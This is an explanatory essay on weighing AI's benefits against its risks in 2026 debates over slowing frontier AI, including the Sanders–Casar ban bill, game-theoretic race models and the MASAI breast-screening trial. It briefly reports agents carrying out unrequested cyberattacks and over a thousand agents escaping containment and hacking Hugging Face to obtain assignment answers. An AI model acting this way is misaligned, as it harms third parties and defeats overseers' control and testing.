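# Weighing the benefits of AI against its risks in decisions on pace and regulation

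## The argument that benefits must be counted, and the main positions

AI systems already predict protein structures, write software and help doctors read medical scans, and the companies that build them expect later systems to do far more. Many people in those companies also expect serious dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Governments have to decide how strictly to regulate AI, and companies have to decide how quickly to improve it. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and superintelligence (roughly, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks). Narrow AI, built for one kind of task such as reading mammograms, causes much less alarm.

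### The argument in its simplest form

An accurate list of AI's risks can still mislead because it leaves out the harms people already suffer. People die every day of cancer, heart disease and old age, and some of them would live if better technology came sooner. A measure that slows AI might therefore prevent some deaths and allow others, and whoever decides on it has to count both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He reverses the title of a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year, and argues that every available path is risky, including the one without superintelligence. Other writers have compared AI development to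 Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The operation carries a large immediate risk but offers many healthier years if it succeeds.

The comparison fits one person better than it fits humanity. A patient who refuses the operation dies, but if humanity refuses superintelligence, people die one at a time and their children carry on. A failed launch could kill everyone, including those who never agreed to it, and leave no descendants. Bostrom acknowledges this limit. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work.

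Critics of the AI industry take the argument seriously, partly because it is hard to answer without giving offence. In *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris describes the "invisible graveyard" that advocates of speed appeal to, which holds all the people whom faster progress might have saved. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. The argument is that if superintelligence can cure it, anyone who wants to slow AI down is in effect letting people die. Harris, who lost his mother to cancer, thinks the weak point is the assumption that superintelligence can cure the disease.

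### Concepts that the comparison needs

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a washing machine has a 5 percent chance of breaking down next year and the repair would cost $400. The expected cost is 0.05 × $400 = $20, so a one-year warranty at $60 is a poor buy for anyone who could afford the repair. The manufacturer can work out the 5 percent from records of thousands of earlier machines, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

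Judging a measure also requires comparing it with the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without it. Say a town lowers the speed limit outside a school and accidents there fall from ten a year to six. If accidents on similar streets with the old limit fell from ten to seven over the same period, because newer cars have better brakes, then the new limit prevented one accident a year rather than four. Bostrom similarly objects that lists of AI's risks compare AI with a world in which nobody falls ill.

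The loss from delaying a technology consists of the benefits people miss because it reaches them later. If a bypass that would prevent three deaths a year opens two years late, the delay leads to six deaths. Lives the road saves after it opens are not part of the loss. Arguments about cancer can easily overcount in this way. If a pause postpones a cure by one year, the loss is the patients who die in that year, not everyone the cure will save afterwards.

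A hazard rate is the chance that an event will happen in a given period, such as a month or a year, if it has not happened already. An old boiler with a hazard rate of 2 percent a month will very probably get through any particular month, but its chance of failing within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5 percent. The risk of death accumulates in the same way for Bostrom's heart patient and, more slowly, for everyone else.

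Catastrophes are larger than everyday harms and also harder to learn from by trial and error. In a hypothetical valley, a bad junction kills one person in a typical year, and a dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning 10,000 people. Each hazard causes one expected death a year. But the residents can rebuild the junction, count the accidents and try again, while they may get no hard evidence about the dam until it bursts. In the debate about AI, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or irreversible loss of human control, and existential risk means the chance of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Fraud, lost jobs and wrong diagnoses are everyday harms, but together they can do a great deal of damage. One contributor to the magazine The Argument, who is less convinced than a colleague by the case that AI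 threatens extinction, still rates AI's risks above those of any other technology because of what it could do to labour markets and education.

### How the question became public in 2026

The heads of AI companies had already been warning about AI for years. Daniel Castro recalls in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that Elon Musk likened AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and that in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In September 2026, insiders went further and asked for a slowdown, and politicians now had to answer them.

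Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a BBC interview quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he spoke of "a strong chance that we could all die" in the immediate future if progress did not slow. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported on 9 September that Evan Hubinger had called Coxon correct and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. This is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, but it is worth hearing because he has unusually good access.

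On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow improvement in the capabilities of AI models and to have outside evaluators inside the companies check on safety (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

President Donald Trump refused the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland the government could set some guardrails, but specified none, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He gave competition with China as his reason, saying "whoever wins AI wins." This argument concerns the consequences of slowing down alone, not AI's medical benefits. If the United States slows down and China does not, the slowdown may affect who builds the most dangerous systems more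 than when they are built. Beijing dismissed the executives' calls as fearmongering. Former president Barack Obama wanted the public involved in the decisions, and Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until federal rules exist. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but several current employees of AI companies endorsed it.

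### Four positions

Bostrom, Castro and Adam Thierer all think delay would bring large losses, but they agree on little else. Bostrom grants that superintelligence might kill everyone, but argues that people now alive would often do well to accept even a high chance of that, though in some cases his model favours waiting a few years. He supports moving quickly to the required capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Castro argues that extinction estimates such as 10 percent have no empirical basis, because no AI system has ever set out on its own to eliminate humanity and nobody has a model that turns present capabilities into a probability of extinction. For extinction to happen, he writes, AI must become vastly more capable, acquire objectives that conflict with human interests, gain resources and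 autonomy, escape detection and then overcome every remaining barrier. He adds that more capable AI would also give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities and testing safeguards. Thierer, writing with Nicholas Thielman in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), focuses on the economy, citing a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

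That last number should carry little weight in the comparison because it is what companies plan to spend, and spending is a cost until the data centres produce something people want. Castro's case is better, but a lack of data cannot show whether the probability is low or high. He also concedes that researchers have demonstrated parts of his chain in controlled settings, so the useful question is how many parts they have demonstrated and how soon the rest might follow.

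Amodei expects both enormous benefits and grave risks from AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he has personal reasons to want that: his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that most people underestimate both the upside and the risks of AI. He proposes pacing, which means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve without halting development. He says two things persuaded him: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His position depends on a delay being short enough that few people die because of it and long enough to make AI much safer. He thinks an extra year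 or two would do. Amodei also runs one of the companies competing to build these models. Open Magazine observes that such companies know the most about their systems and have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

Some people believe in AI's medical benefits but see no need for the present speed of development. Emma Pierson, an AI professor with a mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer, takes this view in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, pointing out that medicine has yet to make full use of the AI it has. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint in AI development, told the Center for Humane Technology that AI can transform medicine, but not in the way its makers promise, and that the promise of a cure is used to justify a race. In a passage that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus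 quotes with approval, she accuses Silicon Valley of misunderstanding "what’s actually limiting medical progress." If Pierson and Javorsky are right, the marginal benefit of speed is small, meaning the extra benefit from the systems or the speed actually in dispute, as opposed to the total benefit of all AI. Delay would then sacrifice little, even if AI as a whole were very valuable to medicine. They would be wrong if much more capable systems could remove the obstacles to medical progress, for example by predicting drug effects so well that doctors needed fewer trials.

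Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk outweighs anything people would lose by waiting. By Bostrom's account, they believe superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, and they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Part of their reasoning, which Soares discussed on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), is that developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and the systems may end up with drives that nobody chose or understands. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, also thinks the danger outweighs what people would lose through delay. So does Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe is the most likely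 outcome on the current path.

How much supporters of this position have to assume depends on the probability of doom. If doom is nearly certain, the benefits of success are too unlikely to justify going ahead. At 1 in 10, the risk alone does not settle the question, at least for people who count only those now alive. A supporter of a long moratorium must then also assume that the generations who would never be born count as well, or that nobody may impose such a gamble on people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

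### Why the comparison is hard

Researchers can measure some benefits of AI directly, for example by testing an algorithm against radiologists on the same images and counting the errors. They have no such test for how likely superintelligence is to destroy humanity. But the largest benefits are speculative too. Amodei's prediction of a cure for most major diseases within ten years and Hubinger's 10 percent estimate of the risk are both forecasts, and anyone who rejects one for lack of an empirical basis should be equally strict with the other.

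The units also differ, because benefits are measured in lives saved, years of health or dollars of economic output, and risks as the probability of extinction or of permanently losing control of AI. To weigh a percentage chance of human extinction against ten trillion dollars, one must first decide what a life is worth, whether a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one now, and whether the death of everyone is worse than the sum of eight billion deaths.

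The people who gain from faster AI development are not always the people who bear its risks. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the same patient bears the risk and benefits from the recovery. With AI, an eighty-year-old woman with heart disease may have much to gain from haste and little to lose, while her newborn great-grandson can wait twenty years for the same medicine and has his whole life at stake. Shareholders profit from a fast launch, but its failure would also kill people who own no shares. People's own prospects also don't reliably predict which side they take. Pierson, whose surgeons removed her ovaries in 2026 because of her cancer risk, has more to gain from a quick cure than most people, but she hopes for delay.

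## Defining the decision and the alternative to it

Governments and companies decide on particular measures, such as a ban on one class of systems or a test that every new model has to pass before release, rather than on AI as a whole. Only the risks a measure would reduce and the benefits it would delay or prevent are relevant to deciding on it. Much public argument ignores this and weighs what AI has already done for patients against what superintelligence might do to humanity, although few real decisions would affect both.

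### Four questions to answer first

Before weighing the benefits and risks, one has to know which AI systems the measure covers, what it does to them, how long it lasts and what would happen without it.

The benefits and risks to weigh depend mostly on which systems the decision covers. A program that reads mammograms, a general model that a doctor asks about drug interactions and a future superintelligence are all called AI, but their benefits and dangers differ.

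Measures also differ in which dangers they address. A ban forbids companies to build a system, a pause stops them for a time, and pacing lets them continue more slowly. A licensing rule lets only approved companies build. A test before release lets a company build any system but keeps the public from using it until it passes, so the test does little about accidents inside the company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports one such accident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment.

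Some measures end on a fixed date. Others end only when a condition is met, such as scientists agreeing that the systems are safe, so their length has to be forecast.

People weighing a pause or regulation most often skip the question of what would happen without it. Suppose a company would have held back its next model for six months anyway to repair security flaws. A compulsory pause over the same six months would neither further delay the model's benefits to patients nor make anyone safer.

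### Total and marginal benefit

Suppose that radiologists working alone find 80 of every 100 breast cancers in a screening programme, that a narrow AI reader raises this to 88, and that a much more capable general model would raise it to 90. The total benefit of AI is then ten more cancers found per 100. But if a pause delays only the general model, and hospitals keep the reader they have, only two of those ten are missed during the pause. An advocate of speed who counts all ten against the pause overstates its harm fivefold.

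The marginal benefit can be a large part of the total. If a future system found a drug for a disease that no current tool or doctor can treat, every patient the drug saved would count in full against a measure that delayed the system.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the mistake of counting present benefits against a ban on future systems when he answered Sanders and Casar in September. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he contrasted AI's "already tangible" benefits with dire risks that "remain speculative". The tangible benefits come from existing systems, such as the mammogram readers that doctors have tested in trials, and doctors could still use those under a ban on superintelligence. Castro also argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. A ban could prevent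 those gains, and past successes are some evidence that they would come, but they are forecasts, just as the risks are.

The opposite mistake is to treat the danger of superintelligence as a reason to restrict AI in general. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres. Their bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites as one of its grounds a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence. The announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the halt as a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity. But a data centre used for experiments in superintelligence can also run software that reads hospital scans, and the danger of the experiments is no reason to refuse that software. The sponsors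 could reply that nobody can train superintelligence without enormous computing power, so blocking data centres is an easy way to stop it. They would then have to account for the ordinary uses that the halt would also hold back.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September is a good test of the four questions because it combines several measures that affect different systems.

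Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The text as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

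The pause is separate and has a much lower threshold. It applies to advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules for these systems. Stan explains that the pause would start at once and last until the new department has hired its staff and written clear rules. From then on, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only if the department had granted them a charter. People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

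Under the September 3 wording, the general models that scientists and doctors use today might have counted as superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model that same day, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks fits the September 3 wording almost exactly. The later wording is narrower, but it leaves open which humans the system has to beat. A general model can outdo a typical adult at translation, programming and medical exam questions but may still fall short of the best translator, programmer and physician. Today's strongest models meet the later definition or come close if the comparison is with ordinary people, but they more plausibly fall outside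 it if the comparison is with leading experts in most fields.

Another clause makes the boundary harder to find. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design biological weapons. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions only as a warning sign. The difference matters for medicine, because much of the knowledge that helps a researcher design a vaccine could also help someone design a virus. If the department treated every precursor as grounds for a ban, some of the models most useful to biologists would be among the first banned.

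Even a model that doesn't meet the definition of superintelligence probably falls under the pause. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above 10²⁵ operations, and a mammogram reader needs only a tiny fraction of that. The threshold therefore covers most frontier models and exempts most narrow AI. Another Senate bill, from 2025, sets the threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. According to news accounts, the Sanders–Casar pause applies to development, so doctors could presumably keep using the models they have. The benefits at stake would then be the improvements that general models would have made during the pause, plus whatever superintelligence would later have added.

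Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object in their R Street Institute analysis that it is "indeterminate", and they are right that this is a serious gap. A president who disliked AI could leave posts in the department empty for years, while one who wanted to win a race with China could fill them within months and approve weak rules. Anyone estimating the bill's downsides should do so for both a short pause and a long one.

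They also point to a tension with Sanders's proposal from the summer that the government take half of the frontier AI companies and pay for public programmes out of AI's profits. The more Congress restricts the industry, they argue, the less there will be to share. The objection is sound, but how much revenue the public would lose depends on how much of these companies' value comes from systems the bill would forbid, and Thierer and Thielman do not estimate that.

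Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and, Roll Call reports, spoke with excitement about the "medical breakthroughs" that AI could bring. This answers the charge that the bill bans AI, but not Castro's better argument that the breakthroughs might come from the very systems the bill would pause.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen without the bill. Castro says that the government and the developers already spend heavily on safety. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office replies that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and that none has done much to back up the promise. Casar said that relying on firms' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." If the companies would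 keep their word anyway, a compulsory pause would add little safety and have few drawbacks. Both the added safety and the drawbacks would be greater if they would not.

Milder laws are also possible. On the day of the announcement, two other members of the House introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents, Common Dreams reported. California already has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the state's governor ordered officials to carry it out faster. Comparing the Sanders–Casar bill with no rules at all would credit the bill with safety that weaker rules might also provide.

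### Whether present or narrow AI would be enough

Many people who want to stop superintelligence say that humanity can have AI's benefits without it. Their best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its preamble begins with the hope that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 15,000 people had signed by 22 October, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

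The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is a higher bar than the Sanders–Casar definition, since it would permit a model that beats most doctors but not the best ones. The prohibition could end. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Its drawback is therefore a delay of unknown length. Nobody has settled who would declare the consensus or how much public support is enough.

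*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects the signatories' reasons. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore uses the same phrase after calling for rapid development of tools that help cure diseases. Bengio is more careful, granting that frontier systems able to surpass most individuals "could unlock solutions to major global challenges". He wants scientists to work out how to make these systems safe on the way to superintelligence.

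Narrow AI does well where the task is fixed, examples are plentiful and someone can check the answer, as in reading a scan or predicting the shape of a protein. Much research is not like this. A biologist who suspects that two diseases share a cause may have to search papers from five fields, write software to combine their data and decide which experiment to run next. A general model can help with all of these tasks, and a policy that allowed only narrow AI would remove that help. A policy that froze AI at today's level would keep it, along with years of benefits from tools that hospitals have barely begun to use, but would give up later improvements.

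A ban on superintelligence alone would let general models keep improving until they reached the banned level, so it appears to forgo the least benefit of these policies. It would still forgo some of the benefit from safe systems below that level, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. To be sure of complying, they would have to stop some way short of the limit, and a regulator would have to make them. The wider this safety margin, the closer the lost benefit comes to what would be lost under the pause.

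Harari and Moore therefore claim more than anyone can know. To show that medicine doesn't need superintelligence, they would have to show that controllable tools can eventually deal with every major disease, and about as quickly as superintelligence would. But researchers disagree sharply on what holds cures back. Harari and Moore's position is stronger if limited to the next few years, while hospitals are still catching up with the tools they have.

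### What rivals would do

A country that pauses does not stop the rest of the world. Castro writes that China will not stop because the United States does, and that the ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger. The argument has support in both parties. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, warned in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that slowing down "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century."

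Suppose American companies would build superintelligence in 2030 and Chinese companies in 2032. If the United States bans it and China continues at the same speed, the ban delays the danger by two years and puts Chinese companies in control of superintelligence instead of American ones. Safety researchers gain two years, which may be very valuable, but the country that uses that time for safety research might not be the one that builds the system.

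By the same reasoning, the ban would do less harm than Castro claims. A cancer drug that a Chinese system discovers in 2032 can treat patients in Ohio, though perhaps later and at a higher price. Castro cannot count all the lost cures against the ban while insisting that China will build the technology that finds them. This does not weaken his argument about the loss of military and economic advantage.

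Sanders proposes a treaty in response, and told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons and that "we can do that again now." The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence in other countries. The American pause would not depend on those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a compulsory pause on those terms. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain has its own bill to ban superintelligent AI. But a British ban would do little to reassure the US government about China.

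*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, models how competing firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe but slows the work. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

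For example, suppose two equal firms race for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 500 in a catastrophe, even if it had stopped racing. If both race and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, each firm's expected result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −60. The table gives one firm's expected result in each case, assuming for simplicity that the danger is the same whether one firm races or two.

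| Chance of catastrophe | Both race | It races alone | It stops, rival races | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.5 | 70 | −25 | 0 |
| 14% | −27 | 16 | −70 | 0 |
| 20% | −60 | −20 | −100 | 0 |

At 5 percent, the firm races whatever its rival does and expects to gain. At 14 percent, it still does better by racing in either case, but both firms would be better off if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement will solve it. At 20 percent, the firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. A promise may then be enough, if each firm believes the other.

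*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models the same shift from competition to coordination. Two firms advance their technology until each chooses to stop for good. The risk at any moment of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits depends on how far the leader has advanced. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

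If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they do eventually stop. They stop at the latest when the proportional increase in profit that a firm would get from continuing, with its rival's technology held fixed, no longer exceeds the hazard rate. In one of the paper's examples, that time is ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)/κ, where β is how fast the prize grows with a firm's own technology, γ is how much a lead increases its share, λ₀ is the initial hazard rate and κ is the rate at which the hazard grows. With the illustrative values β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, firms that split the market equally whatever they do (γ = 0) stop at about time 1.0, and the chance of disaster by then is 22 percent. If being ahead increases a firm's share (γ = 1), they stop at about 3.5 and the chance is 78 percent. These figures are not estimates for real AI companies, but they show how much danger rivalry alone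 can add.

Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in their model. When each firm thinks it quite likely that the other would not stop under any circumstances, the only equilibrium in the case they study is for both to race until disaster. More openness usually helps, but it can also lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

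Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may apply to countries. If it does, the argument about rivals depends on how dangerous both governments think the technology is. If Washington and Beijing both consider the risk small, an American pause will not persuade China to stop. If both consider it large, each has reason to follow the other, and inspections that let each see what the other is doing become more valuable than a head start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues similarly find that a firm that credibly commits to more caution can lead its competitors to slow down.

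In both economic models, the players know the risk they are taking. Trump and the Chinese government have each dismissed the AI executives' warnings, so for now neither has given the other much reason to expect it would stop.

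## Measuring benefits already delivered in medicine and on the roads

Researchers have measured some of what AI already does for patients and road users, so this part of the comparison involves less guesswork than the rest. (Drug discovery is an exception, because most of its promised benefit is still to come.) But a claimed benefit can be anything from a high test score to fewer deaths across a country, and people arguing in public seldom specify which they mean.

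### Four levels of evidence

Accuracy on test data is the weakest evidence of benefit. Researchers give the software cases whose answers they already know and count how many it gets right. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a program on the old screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose breast cancer was found only later. Two radiologists then checked whether the program had marked the right spot. The women already had their diagnoses, so the test could not help them. Good test results may also fail to carry over to other hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, cites a sepsis warning system that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

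Better decisions by professionals are stronger evidence of benefit, but an accurate model does not guarantee them. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 percent and doctors who could not scored 74 percent, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Better outcomes for patients, such as fewer deaths or complications, are even stronger evidence. A correct diagnosis does not guarantee them, since some patients cannot afford the treatment and others would have recovered anyway. The strongest and rarest evidence is an effect on a whole population, such as a fall in a country's breast cancer deaths that nothing else explains. Such an effect depends on how many hospitals use the software as well as how well it works.

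Most claims about medical AI cover only its accuracy or its effect on decisions, because measuring its effect on patients' health takes so many patients. Suppose 2 percent of a clinic's patients get worse after treatment, and software would prevent one in ten of those cases. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, researchers would expect 18 bad outcomes with the software and 20 without it, a gap that chance often produces. They would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, whereas they can test accuracy on stored images without any new patients.

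### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every image, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Because assignment was random, differences in age or health between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

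Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines it with the earlier results on detection and workload, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
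| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The 29 percent rise in cancers found at screening is well beyond what chance would produce. The result is weaker for interval cancers, which appear between screenings and matter because they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. Gommers and her colleagues set out to show that AI was not more than 20 percent worse, and they succeeded. Science Media Centre Spain told journalists in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that AI had "achieved a 12% reduction". That is the best single estimate, but there may have been no reduction at all.

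Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 came to light between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have turned up at a later screening or never troubled the woman. Finding a dangerous tumour a year or two early can make treatment gentler and more likely to succeed, but finding a harmless one, which doctors call overdiagnosis, puts a healthy woman through unnecessary treatment. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel judges that the extra detection was probably a real benefit, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reassuring, though some small invasive tumours grow so slowly that they may never cause harm.

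MASAI cannot show whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. As Sánchez points out, none of its analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Few women in such a trial die of the disease within two years, so researchers would have to follow participants much longer to see a difference in deaths.

The saving in radiologists' time is less dramatic but much more certain. Many screening programmes are short of radiologists, and new guidelines that extend screening to younger and older women will add to the workload, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme.

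The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 percent. Developers may be right that a trial tested an obsolete product, but the newer version may not have improved where patients need it most.

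### From the trial to a national figure

Suppose a country screens 2 million women a year and two radiologists read each mammogram. At 1.4 extra detections per 1,000 women, AI would find 2,800 more cancers a year. Estimating how many lives this would save requires three assumptions.

One concerns uptake. If only half the clinics use the software, the figure falls to 1,400.

Another assumption is that the country's women and radiologists resemble those in the trial. Effects often shrink in routine use. Sánchez cites a trial in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 routine colonoscopies and reports detection rates of 29.5 percent with AI and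 27.3 percent without. For mammography, the European panel cites two studies without random assignment in which detection rose by 17 and 18 percent, compared with 29 percent in MASAI. An 18 percent rise from 5.0 cancers detected per 1,000 women would be 0.9 more per 1,000.

The last assumption, about what the extra detection leads to, matters most and has the least evidence. The table's percentages of women saved are illustrative.

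| | Favourable | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI each year | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Extra cancers found per 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Extra cancers found | 2,800 | 900 | 450 |
| Share of these women whom earlier detection saves | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Lives saved a year | 280 | 45 | about 5 |

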